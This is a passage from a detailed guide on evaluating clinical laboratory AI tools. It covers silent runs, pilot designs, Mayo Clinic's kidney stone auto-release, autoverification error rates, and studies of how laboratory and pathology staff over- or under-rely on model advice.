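The example laboratory wants 300 contaminated panels, enough to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3.4 percentage points if staff could identify them all. At 1,000 panels a day and a prevalence of 0.5%, that takes 60 days. The eight weeks in the stage table would produce about 280, which is nearly as good. If the prevalence were 0.05%, collecting 300 would take 600 days, and the laboratory would have to share the work with other sites or accept a less precise estimate. At 1.5% it would take only 20 days, but the run should still last longer to include different reagent lots and enough weekends.

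In 60 days, the tool would raise about 870 flags, of which about 270 would be correct. Reviewing them all at six minutes each would take 87 hours. Reviewing 1,000 unflagged panels as well, about 17 a day, would bring the total to about 187 hours, or about three hours a day.

The laboratory can't check some flags because the patients lack suitable earlier and later panels. If 40% of the flagged patients have them, the laboratory can check about 350 flags, enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within five percentage points. Patients with these panels are mostly inpatients who have blood taken often, so the estimate may not apply to outpatients.

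The laboratory will know much sooner how much work the tool's flags will create. A week should bring about 100 flags, and 200 would clearly indicate a problem with the tool or the data feed. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook on AI in academic medical centres, lists the number of alerts among the things that cannot be learned from stored data.

### Why misses stay hidden

The tool is expected to miss about 30 of the 300 contaminated panels, and these will be among the 59,000 it doesn't flag. That is about one in 2,000, so a random audit of 1,000 unflagged panels would find half a missed case on average.

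An audit that finds no misses is therefore weak evidence. This would happen about 60% of the time at the expected sensitivity of 90%, and about 36% of the time if the tool caught only 80% of contamination. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 1,000 panels is compatible with a miss rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean almost three missed panels a day and a sensitivity of only about 60%. Staff would have to review about 20,000 panels to find ten misses.

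Random audits work well when a fault is common. Maucione and colleagues had experts review 1,000 randomly chosen sets of blood counts, mostly from inpatients, at each of two institutions. An earlier study had estimated that about 4% of such sets were contaminated. At the chosen threshold, the models caught only 40% of the contaminated counts at one institution and 35% at the other, and about 33 and 24 of every 1,000 unflagged counts, respectively, were contaminated. The same audit at the example laboratory would probably find one or none.

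Staff can also find faults the tool misses by checking the results where faults are most common. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes an algorithm that Baron and colleagues developed to help staff spot glucose results falsely raised by drip fluid. In use, it identified only 14 of the 43 affected samples with results above 28 mmol/L (about 500 mg/dL). Very few patients have glucose that high, so staff can review every result in that range.

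A laboratory has other ways to look for misses, each with a different blind spot.

The tool's results are easiest to mark right or wrong on spiked specimens, such as the mixtures of plasma and drip fluid from local validation. Staff can run these through the live system under a test patient's name, with a copy of a previous panel for the tool to compare against. With 100 specimens that each contain 10% fluid, the laboratory can measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within six percentage points. But a good result may not carry over to real specimens. Maucione and colleagues' models had AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on simulated contamination, yet missed most of the real cases that the experts found.

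Sampling near the threshold finds misses with less work. Suppose 1,200 unflagged panels scored just below the threshold during the run and contain 20 of the 30 misses. Reviewing a random half would find about 10, which the laboratory would double to estimate the total in the group. The other 10 misses would be among about 58,000 panels with low scores. If staff found one of those in a random sample of 1,000, they would estimate 58 misses in that group instead of 10, so the estimate is almost useless. These misses are also the most worrying, because the tool scored them well below the threshold.

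A second method can find misses whatever score the tool gave. The blood count from the same draw is a good candidate, since drip fluid dilutes the blood cells too. The tool's sensitivity is then roughly:

sensitivity ≈ contaminated panels found by both methods ÷ contaminated panels found by the second method

If staff use the blood counts to find 80 panels that they confirm as contaminated, and the tool had flagged 68 of them, its sensitivity is about 85%, give or take eight points. The second method can miss many cases without biasing the estimate, provided that it does not tend to miss the same ones as the tool. In practice, heavy contamination is easier to detect with both methods, so the estimate will usually be too high. Staff have to confirm each case because, in Maucione and colleagues' pairs, a contaminated blood count did not always come with a contaminated panel.

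The second method gives the example laboratory its best estimate of sensitivity. Spiked specimens can show how much fluid must be present before the tool raises a flag, and panels near the threshold can show whether to lower it. A small random audit is still worth doing to detect gross failure. The stage table sets no minimum sensitivity for the silent run because the laboratory could not measure sensitivity reliably enough to pass or fail the tool on it.

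### When a hidden flag points to a dangerous report

Suppose the tool flags a panel with a glucose of 590 mg/dL, and the technologist, who can't see the flag, phones the ward with the result. The patient's real glucose is 100 mg/dL, and a doctor may be about to order insulin. The laboratory can't act on every hidden flag and still call the run silent, but if it acts on none, it may have a warning on file that could have prevented serious harm.

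The director should decide before the run starts when to act on hidden flags, and the answer depends on whether an error has been confirmed. A flag alone is a suspicion from an unproven tool, and about two in three will be wrong. Leaving most flags hidden is defensible because patients receive the same care as they would without the tool. Once reviewers confirm that a panel was contaminated, however, the laboratory has a known error. CLIA requires a laboratory that detects an error in a reported result to promptly notify whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report, even during a silent run. Reviewers therefore need a way to pass confirmed errors to the bench the same day, and they should not save their reviews for the end of the month.

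Next-day review is too late for the glucose of 590. The example laboratory could make a narrow exception for flagged results that might lead to immediate, dangerous treatment, such as a glucose above 500 mg/dL. An alert would go to a senior technologist who is not judging the tool's accuracy. That person would compare the result with the patient's previous one, call the ward and ask for a clean specimen if the result looks doubtful. The laboratory would record each intervention. It could still count these cases when measuring accuracy, because the tool's score was fixed before anyone intervened, but it couldn't use them to show what would have happened without the tool.

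The exception has to cover every shift, because nobody will see a warning sent to an empty office at night. If the exception catches several dangerous results in the first weeks, the laboratory should act at once rather than wait for the trial to end. It can add an ordinary rule that holds very high glucose results for a check against the patient's previous value.

### What the silent run leaves out

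Nobody sees the warnings during a silent run, so it cannot show whether technologists would believe them, ignore them or become less careful with unflagged panels. Campanella and colleagues call for a further trial in which the model's predictions guide care, since their projected reduction in rapid tests assumes that doctors would skip them.

The silent run can, however, measure the most the tool could add to what staff already catch. If the tool correctly flags 4.5 panels a day and staff already catch one of them, it can add at most 3.5. If technologists act on 80% of those additional warnings, the gain is 2.8 panels a day. Measuring how often they act on warnings requires a pilot, because they don't see the tool's output during the silent run.

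Once people act on a tool's output, they change the data used to judge it. Corbin and colleagues explain that if their own models led doctors to stop ordering tests with predictable results, those results would disappear from the records and the models would look worse than they were. A laboratory can avoid part of this problem later by withholding some outputs at random, which Stanford's system allows, but that means knowingly hiding warnings from staff who have begun to rely on them. Good accuracy figures are much easier to collect during the silent run.

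## Piloting the tool and extending its authority in steps

A pilot tests the staff and the tool together, so the laboratory needs a comparison to show whether the tool caused any improvement. Mayo Clinic's kidney stone test is one of the few with published results from both the first checks and automatic release.

### Mayo Clinic's kidney stone test

Mayo analyses more than 90,000 kidney stones a year. Staff clean, dry and crush each stone, then measure which wavelengths of infrared light the powder absorbs. Each mineral has a different absorption pattern. A technologist compares the resulting curve, called a spectrum, with reference spectra, estimates the percentage of each mineral and types the result into the laboratory information system. A second technologist checks the entry before the laboratory reports the result.

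Misidentifying the type of kidney stone can lead to the wrong treatment. Doctors may make the urine less acidic for uric acid stones and more acidic for struvite stones, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Kidney Stone Spectra Analysis* (Day, Erdahl and colleagues, 2023).

Day's team trained models on the laboratory's archived spectra, using the technologists' readings as the correct answers. The main model assigns an overall composition. Each of the others detects one mineral and supplements the main model when its confidence is low. On 16,491 stored spectra, the tool's readings agreed with the technologists' 95.2% of the time. Two readings counted as agreeing if they listed the same minerals, with percentages no more than 20 points apart.

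### A year of checking reports after release

From 29 October 2020 to 28 October 2021, two people continued to read and check every stone. The tool then read the same spectra, and twice a week the staff received a list of reports that differed from the tool's reading. A qualified technologist reviewed each disagreement and decided whether the report was wrong.

The tool read 81,517 spectra, and its results matched 90.0% of the reports. That left 8,129 disagreements, or about 78 on each list, and 62 of them revealed an incorrect report. The laboratory corrected those reports and usually told the doctor within a day of finding the error.

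Only about one disagreement in 130 therefore led to a correction. A tool that held reports before release could not work with so many false alarms, but here no patient waited while staff went through the list.

| Who found the error | Year before | Year with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 4 | 12 |
| The patient's doctor | 6 | 4 |
| The tool | – | 62 |
| Total corrections | 10 | 78 |
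| Corrections per 10,000 stones | 1.2 | 9.6 |

The correction rate rose nearly eightfold (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 15.2), but this doesn't mean the laboratory's work got worse. The tool read each spectrum only after the report had gone out, so it could not have caused the errors it found. Errors found by staff also rose, but nine of the 12 came from one person's mistake. If technologists made errors at the same rate the year before, about 60 wrong reports from that year were never corrected.

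A laboratory should record when each error happened and who found it. One that instead treated a rise in corrected reports as a stop criterion would have switched off a useful tool.

Even 78 is probably too low, because nobody looked again when the technologist and the tool made the same mistake and therefore agreed. Such mistakes could happen fairly easily, because the models had learned from technologists' readings, some of which Day and colleagues found to be wrong.

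Paul Jannetto, who directs the laboratory, says in Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *New AI-augmented test refines kidney stone analysis* that the tool caught typographical errors and could prevent more errors than review by two people. The study supports a narrower claim, that the tool, used as a third check, found errors the first two checks had missed. Nobody tested it against two people on equal terms. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Analyzing Kidney Stone Composition* (Isha and Shah, 2023) also points out that the laboratory corrected fewer than one report in 1,000 even with the tool.

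### From checking to automatic release

That same year, Day and colleagues worked out which results the tool might one day release without human review. A result qualified if the model's confidence and the spectrum's match to a reference library were both high enough. The exact cut-offs are in the paper's supplement. People still read every stone, so the researchers could test this rule without risk to patients.

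About 40% of stones qualified. The tool agreed with the report on 98.7% of these and on 84.3% of the rest. On stored spectra, agreement among qualifying stones had been 99.5%, so the disagreement rate more than doubled in live work, from 0.5% to 1.3%. It also depended heavily on the type of stone:

| Composition | Stones | Share that qualified | Agreement among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure calcium oxalate monohydrate | 26,801 | 80% | 99.7% |
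| Pure uric acid | 4,502 | 88% | 100% |
| Pure calcium oxalate dihydrate | 1,370 | 56% | 100% |
| 80% calcium phosphate, 10% of each calcium oxalate | 761 | 14% | 55% |
| All stones | 81,517 | 40% | 98.7% |

The calcium phosphate mixture in the fourth row accounts for only 105 of the 32,273 qualifying stones but 47 of their 408 disagreements. To keep such stones out of automatic release, the laboratory would have to exclude the answers that the model tends to give for them. It could not exclude the mixture itself, because the groups appear to follow the technologist's reading, which would not exist if the tool released the result alone.

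The 408 disagreements are also a reason for caution about the whole rule. Even if they included all 62 errors that the tool exposed, reviewers left the original report unchanged in at least 346 cases, or 1.1% of the qualifying stones. That is more than ten times the rate of known errors in the human reports. Some of these differences may have been harmless, such as a small amount of a minor mineral, but a laboratory should review each one before it lets the tool release anything.

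Day and colleagues thought it was still too early for full use. Regulatory and staffing issues remained, and Mayo also needed a connection that would show technologists the tool's reading in real time instead of on a list days later.

Mayo later built the tool into the live test. According to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Kidney stones*, results from common or easy spectra can go out automatically if they meet defined criteria for quality and accuracy, and a technologist reviews the harder ones. *AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release Improves Quality, Efficiency, Cost-Effectiveness* (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024) compared the first six months with the same six months a year earlier. The laboratory analysed 44,830 stones. The tool could help interpret 92% of them, and it released 45% of those without secondary human review, which is about 18,600 results, or 41% of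 all stones.

The researchers report an "apparent" 40% reduction in incorrect results. They are right to be careful, because the number of known errors depends on how thoroughly people check. In the first study, more checking produced more corrections. After automatic release, fewer people read each spectrum, so a fall in known errors could mean either that reports improved or that staff missed more errors. Only an equally thorough check of both periods could show which happened.

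How much a 40% fall shows also depends on the number of errors. At the rate found in the year of checking, it would be a fall from about 43 errors in six months to 26, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 25. At the rate of known errors in the year before that, it would be a fall from five or six to three, which would be very weak evidence of a real change.

Efficiency improved by 20% and staff satisfaction rose. The efficiency gain was smaller than the share of results released automatically, probably because staff still had to clean, dry and crush every stone, and the easy spectra were already quick to read. The cost per stone fell by $0.23, which saved about $10,000 over the six months. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of Mayo's volume would save about $2,000 a year, so the savings alone would not justify building such a tool.

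The test was still in use in October 2025, when Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Accurate Kidney Stone Analysis* (2025) offered training on it. Mayo has since had to deal with how the tool's own readings affect retraining, but it does not appear to have published error rates beyond the first six months. Going back would also be harder now than during the year of checking, when staff could have ignored the twice-weekly list at any time. If Mayo switched off automatic release now, staff would have roughly 100 more results a day to review.

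### Comparing work with and without the tool

Both Mayo studies compare one period with an earlier one. This design is the easiest because the laboratory already has the old records, but anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result. Comparing the same months of the year removes seasonal differences but not the effect of a new instrument or a change of staff. The first study mostly avoids this problem because each of the 62 corrections came from the tool's list, so they can be traced to the tool without comparing years.

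A short before-and-after pilot can also measure the effect of staff learning to use the tool rather than the effect of the tool itself. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* describes a laboratory where turnaround time for prostate biopsies rose at first, then fell by about nine hours once staff had adapted. Use of extra stains fell by about a third. If the laboratory had stopped after the first few weeks, it would have concluded that the tool slowed it down. Plotting the results week by week shows this kind of change.

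In two trials called CONFIDENT, University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands alternated between two weeks with its AI tools and two weeks without them. The breast cancer trial examined sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to receive fluid draining from the tumour. Pathologists look for cancer in these nodes on slides with an ordinary stain. If they find none, the laboratory adds antibody stains that make tumour cells stand out, which cost about €25 a slide. The trial tested whether Visiopharm software that outlines suspicious areas would help pathologists find the cancer without these extra stains.

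Tumour detection suits a pilot because extra stains show what the pathologist missed. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* contrasts it with tasks such as grading a cancer, which have no such reference in everyday practice.

van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, report these results:

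| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens | 100 | 90 |
| Specimens with tumour cells | 25 | 34 |
| Specimens with deposits of 2 mm or more | 4 | 13 |
| Tumour found only with extra stains | 10 of 25 (40%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Average reading time | 3 min 41 s | 6 min 4 s |

The raw difference in the need for extra stains is small, with a relative risk of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.65), so the tool could have reduced or increased that need. But the weeks with the tool happened to include fewer large deposits, which are the easiest to see. Adjusting for size lowered the relative risk to 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88), a clear advantage for the tool. The main result therefore depends on a statistical adjustment in only 59 specimens with tumour cells.

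Assigning each specimen at random would probably have given a better balance, but the pathologists thought it impractical to switch the tool on and off from case to case. The time saving is also uncertain because it comes from 27 readings by two pathologists, timed with a stopwatch by a researcher beside them.

The researchers estimate that the tool saved about €3,000 in stains, not counting the price of the tool itself. They consider a price of €1 to €3 per image reasonable. The tool read about 945 slides, so it would have cost between €945 and €2,835, leaving little or no net saving at the upper end.

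*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) describes the other CONFIDENT trial, which tested a different company's software on prostate biopsies. The ISRCTN trial registry lists the same two-week alternation for both trials.

For the example laboratory, alternating periods would suit the eight-week pilot in which the tool holds panels on the day shift. Switching every week would give four weeks with holds and four without, with about 56 contaminated panels in each set of four weeks. Suppose staff stop 11 of the 56 without holds and 42 with them. Chance could not plausibly explain this difference, but the laboratory would know these numbers only if it could identify the contaminated panels. The tool should keep running unseen in the weeks without holds so that reviewers search for contamination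 in the same way throughout.

Each "off" week also gives the day shift practice at working without the tool, as they would have to after a rollback. The main drawback is that staff remember what they learned while using it. A technologist who has seen many flagged panels may recognise contamination without its help the following week, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

**Staggered start.** Sometimes a laboratory can't keep switching a tool on and off, for example because each change needs work by the IT department. It can then start the tool on different benches or at different sites on different dates, preferably in random order, and compare those that have started with those still waiting:

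effect = change where the tool has started − change over the same weeks where it has not

Suppose median turnaround falls from 80 to 65 minutes on the first bench and, over the same weeks, from 80 to 72 minutes on a bench without the tool, because the laboratory has hired more staff. The tool's effect is 7 minutes, not 15. This estimate assumes that both benches would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is less likely if one handles emergencies and the other routine work. Staff who move between benches can also take new habits with them.

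Few laboratories have enough sites to do this well. ISRCTN also lists a study of prostate software at three English hospitals. With three sites there can be at most three start dates, and one unusual month at one hospital could change the result. The example laboratory already plans to extend holding from days to evenings and then nights. It should measure all three shifts from the start, so that it can use evenings and nights as a comparison until holding is extended to them.

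| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Whether results changed | Other changes may be responsible | Errors that staff can trace to a particular check |
| Alternating periods | Whether the same staff do better with the tool | Staff carry over what they learn; periods may differ by chance | Tools that are easy to switch off |
| Staggered start | Whether results change when the tool arrives, beyond any general trend | Needs several comparable benches or sites | Tools that must stay on once installed |

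In all of these designs, the laboratory should change one thing at a time. Mayo's model stayed fixed during the year of checking, but the content and frequency of the lists changed as staff asked for improvements. Day and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation because it is hard to tell which form of the list worked best. If, in the same week, the example laboratory extended the tool to evenings and let it release results, it would not know which change had caused a new problem.

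### What a 0.62% false-negative rate means

A pilot of a tool that releases results needs especially clear error figures. One such tool is the verification system that Zhu and colleagues built for a biochemistry laboratory. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, Zhu's team developed it with 6,382 reports, each containing up to 38 biochemical measurements and the patient's demographic details. The best of their three models was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In operational testing, the system passed 88.14% of reports, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%.

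The 0.62% could mean different things, and the review does not give the number it is a percentage of. Suppose the system checks 1,000 reports, of which 100 have a fault:

| If 0.62% is a share of | Faulty reports released |
|---|---|
| All faulty reports | about 0.6 |
| All passed reports | about 5.5 |
| All reports | about 6.2 |

The first meaning is the usual one in statistics, but the others are about ten times worse for patients. A laboratory considering such a system should ask for the counts.

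The figure also depends on how the researchers decided which reports were faulty. If they relied on experienced staff, any error those staff missed would count as a correct release. The percentage does not measure how serious the errors were or include sound reports that the system held. It held about 119 in every 1,000 reports, and some of those were probably sound.

Median turnaround fell from 89 to 68 minutes, but the median can hide delays. The system passed 88% of reports, so the median mostly describes those. The other 12% could have taken twice as long as before without changing the median. A laboratory should report turnaround separately for held results and give the time within which 95% of all reports go out.

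It is also unclear how much the learned model contributed. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* cites approval rates for rule-based systems from about 75% to, in rare cases, 95%, so 88% is good but not exceptional. If staff had previously checked every report by hand, ordinary rules might have saved much of the same time. The fairest test would be to run the model and a well-designed set of rules on the same reports and count the faulty results each releases.

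### Letting a tool act alone on some cases

Mayo lets its software finish the easy cases and gives the rest to people. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar division in medicine generally. Most hospitals keep a clinician in charge of every decision, but the paper finds little evidence that this improves overall performance. Seeing the tool's answer can bias the clinician, and reviewing every case limits the time saved. People and software also tend to make different mistakes, so dividing the cases well could produce better results than either alone. In one radiology study the paper cites, software handled the cases it was confident about, and sensitivity rose by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists.

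Jia and colleagues propose three routes for a case: the software decides alone, the clinician decides without the software, or the clinician decides after seeing the software's answer. When choosing a route, the team has to weigh the model's confidence along with the type of task, the patient's history, the consequences of each answer, and the known weaknesses of both the software and the people. A confident "normal" might therefore go out automatically, while a confident "cancer" would still go to a pathologist because so much depends on it.

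Their example is a tool for biopsies of the large bowel, which make up about 10% of tissue requests. Only 30–40% of these biopsies are normal, so even if the tool could report every normal one alone, it would take over only 3–4% of all requests. That could still help a department with too few pathologists, but it is a small return for the work of defining and testing the rules.

Models can be confident and wrong, especially when a case differs from anything in their training data, which is why Jia and colleagues want other criteria besides confidence. Under Mayo's rule, for example, if the model gave a strange spectrum a high confidence score but the spectrum didn't match the reference library, a person would read it.

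A more difficult objection is that removing the human check may also remove the only way to find errors. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues think that software should not diagnose cancer without a pathologist's supervision, partly because of the ethical and legal consequences of a wrong diagnosis. But they propose relying more on their own tool by skipping the extra stains when a pathologist using it finds no cancer, except in patients who had drug treatment before surgery. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if the laboratory kept the stains for all negative cases.

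Most of the savings would therefore come from removing the safety check, which the trial only weakly supports. The tool alone outlined 23 of 24 micrometastases, deposits smaller than 2 mm that usually affect treatment. Pathologists using the tool without the extra stains found only eight of ten (confidence interval 44% to 97.5%). The researchers accept that some misses are likely and think the savings justify the risk. They also note that the stains cover only part of each node. But once the laboratory stops staining negative specimens, it can no longer measure how many cancers it misses. It could keep staining a random tenth of them to estimate this and still save most of the money.

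Staff have to check enough released results to rule out an unacceptable error rate. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a rule-based system that was also introduced in stages. Two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that the system passed during the trial stage and found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 2% of the passed results, or about 90, could still have been wrong. After the system went live, it passed another 43,224 results in three months. Staff could also judge its rules by reading them, but a laboratory using a learned model has to rely more on the sample.

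Laboratories already use rules to release results that nobody reads, so automatic release by a model is not a completely new kind of risk. It is reasonable when the cases are well defined, release requires a second condition as well as the model's confidence, and staff continue to check enough released results to find the model's mistakes. For the example laboratory, the proposed first group is normal outpatient panels held only by a delta check. The restriction to outpatients matters most, because few of them are on a drip. Requiring normal results offers less protection than it seems to, since saline from a drip can make a high potassium look normal.

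The tool would also be overruling the delta check's warning on these panels, so the stage table requires a technologist's agreement until staff have checked 3,000 panels. That takes 100 days if 30 panels a day qualify, but almost three years if only three do, in which case the laboratory would do better to leave these panels to its technologists.

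## How staff follow, override and report on the tool

A technologist can overrule a correct warning (under-reliance) or accept a wrong one (over-reliance). Experiments have found both errors, which seem to depend largely on how often the tool is wrong and whether the person has information that the tool lacks.

### Staff who overruled a better model

Farrell, whose team later used blood groups to check a model for mislabelled tubes, first tested how laboratory staff supervise such a model. In *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021), staff volunteers reviewed 510 sets of results for electrolytes, urea and creatinine. Each set paired a patient's current results with earlier ones from the previous seven days, and in half of the sets a computer had simulated a mislabelled tube. The volunteers saw the model's prediction and the results behind it, then made the final decision.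 The published rates correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Staff supervising the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled sets caught, of 255 | 188 | 231 |
| Mislabelled sets missed | 67 | 24 |
| Correct sets called mislabelled, of 255 | 29 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 92.5% |

The staff made 58 more mistakes than the model would have made alone. With only two possible answers, each override either changes a correct prediction to a wrong one or corrects a wrong one. The staff must therefore have overridden at least 58 correct predictions, and more if they also corrected some wrong ones.

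*Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes an earlier experiment on a similar task, in which a model was better than seven of 11 laboratory experts at finding planted errors in glucose and HbA1c results, and no worse than the other four. Farrell's study found that people can reject a better answer even when they see it on the screen.

But the 50% error rate is far higher than in routine work. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* gives an estimate of about 1 mislabelled tube in 1,000, which is probably too low because many errors go unreported. Graham and Master use 1 in 3,500. At the specificities in Farrell's study, the model would wrongly flag about 55 of 1,000 tubes with one mislabelled, and staff would wrongly flag about 114, too many for either to be workable. If the model rejected specimens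 without staff review at that threshold, the laboratory would discard dozens of correctly labelled specimens for each mislabelled one it caught.

People would also behave differently at the lower rate. Someone who expects every second set to be wrong may find a modest change in creatinine suspicious, but someone who has dismissed 50 false flags since the last real error probably won't.

The volunteers also had no patient at risk and could not phone a ward. A technologist who doubts a real specimen can check the blood group, ask who drew the blood or request a new tube. The volunteers could only weigh several small numerical changes at once, which is what the model was built to do. The study therefore doesn't justify removing the human check in laboratories.

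The result supports a narrower rule that staff should clear a mislabelling flag only on new evidence, such as a blood group or a second specimen, and not by rechecking the numbers the model has already used.

### Explanations, agreement and trust

One possible remedy is to show staff why the model raised a flag. *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), Farrell's follow-up, tested this on 1,590 sets of results. The half of the volunteers who saw explanations with the predictions agreed with the model 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the half who saw predictions alone, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.46). Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity did not differ either.

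If the two groups reviewed equal numbers of sets, explanations could still have lowered agreement by about two percentage points or raised it by about five. A large effect is therefore unlikely for this type of explanation and task. A different display, such as the patient's last four panels in a row, might do better because it would give the technologist something to check.

The study measured trust by agreement, but people can agree with a model without trusting it. Suppose a technologist ignores the model and is right 80% of the time, while the model is right 92.5% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 74% of sets and both wrong on 1.5%, so they will agree on about 76%. Agreement of 82% could therefore reflect only a little reliance on the model.

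Low agreement with a good tool can show that staff overrule it too often. If the model in the follow-up was also right on about 92.5% of sets, someone who overruled only its mistakes would have agreed with it that often, about ten percentage points more than the volunteers did. To measure trust more directly, researchers need to know what each person thought before seeing the prediction and whether the prediction changed their mind.

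### Pathologists who accepted wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, made that comparison with 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate on screen. One kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

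A tool can make estimates more accurate on average and still cause errors at the point where a decision changes. With the model, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with a ten-second countdown. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant crossed the 25% decision threshold to agree with the model. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

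The 38 harmful changes are 7% of all assisted estimates. The countdown didn't change how many there were, with 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with 19 cases per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that participants leaned on the model more when hurried. The researchers measured reliance with this formula:

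reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − model| + |final − first|)

For example, a pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the model less.

Some of this movement would have happened anyway, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. The formula also counts any change as reliance, even a move away from the model. A group that made both estimates without the model would have shown how much was ordinary variation. An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), adds that time pressure in real work comes from a pile of cases rather than a countdown, and that participants may have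 taken less care than they would at work.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested a much more accurate tool that they had developed. Eight pathologists each read 658 lung cases with and without it, at least four weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the tool and 91.7% with it. The tool was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer.

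In 81 of the 93 readings where pathologists accepted the tool's wrong diagnosis, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the tool. Only 12 had changed from a correct diagnosis to the tool's wrong one. In another 26 of the 120 readings, the final diagnosis was correct. Even if the pathologists had been right unaided in all 26, wrong advice would have led them to abandon about three in ten of their correct diagnoses. The overall harm was small mainly because the tool was seldom wrong. While those 12 diagnoses changed from correct to wrong, 477 changed from wrong to correct.

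Another 20 diagnoses changed from correct to wrong without the pathologist adopting a wrong answer from the tool. This makes it more likely that some of the changes in Rosbach's experiment were also ordinary variation.

The 81 shared mistakes are harder for a laboratory to notice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, use the term "false confirmation" for cases where a wrong prediction resembles a person's own wrong answer and makes them surer of it. In their analysis, pathology staff followed the model more closely when its estimate resembled their own mistaken one. Staff don't override the tool in these cases, so an override log would record them as successes.

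A smaller study in France found both over-reliance and under-reliance. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to grade 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without a model. With it, they detected 88.8% of invasive cancers, up from 82.7%. They still missed a cancer in 35 of 312 assisted readings. In five of these, the pathologist had found the cancer without the model but missed it after seeing a wrong prediction. In 15 others, the model correctly predicted cancer but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis.

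The model had labelled all of its wrong predictions on the missed cancers as low confidence. The less experienced pathologists seem to have disregarded the labels, although there were too few readings to show much about the effect of experience. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions. A simpler alternative is to withhold those predictions, so that the pathologist reads those slides unaided.

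| Study | How often the tool was wrong | Correct unaided answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 38 of 560 assisted estimates (6.8%) |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% of assisted readings | 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%) |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 15% of slides with invasive cancer | 5 of 312 assisted readings of cancer slides (1.6%) |

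Wrong advice can do much more damage once people trust a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers staged the suggestions and made them wrong unusually often, so accuracy may not fall by the same amount elsewhere. The order is realistic, though, because staff who come to trust a tool in its first month may keep trusting it if its advice gets worse in the second.

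In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, an older experiment on liver cancer, pathologists were right on 76% of the most difficult cases unaided, but on only 31% of those where the model was wrong. This may be partly because images that a model misclassifies are also hard for people.

### What staff do with tools in daily work

At UTMB, the prostate tool has changed the order of work more than the amount. Pathologists begin with the slides it rates as suspicious because they have to order extra stains by late morning or risk delaying the case by a day. Vidarshi Muthukumarana told Albert that this has roughly halved the time she spends sorting cases. Diagnosis takes as long as before because she still reads every slide, and a biopsy can fill 36 of them.

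If the tool rates a cancer as unlikely, this should therefore usually delay the diagnosis by a day rather than prevent it, as long as the second reading is as careful as it would have been without the rating. Muthukumarana says that the tool hasn't missed a cancer in her cases, but she would have the same impression if she had begun to read low-rated slides less carefully. The department could check by having a colleague who can't see the ratings reread a sample of the low-rated slides.

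Doctors at Emory University, by contrast, largely ignored their brain-bleed alert. This is under-reliance only in a narrow sense, because a correct alert could still add nothing to what the doctors already knew.

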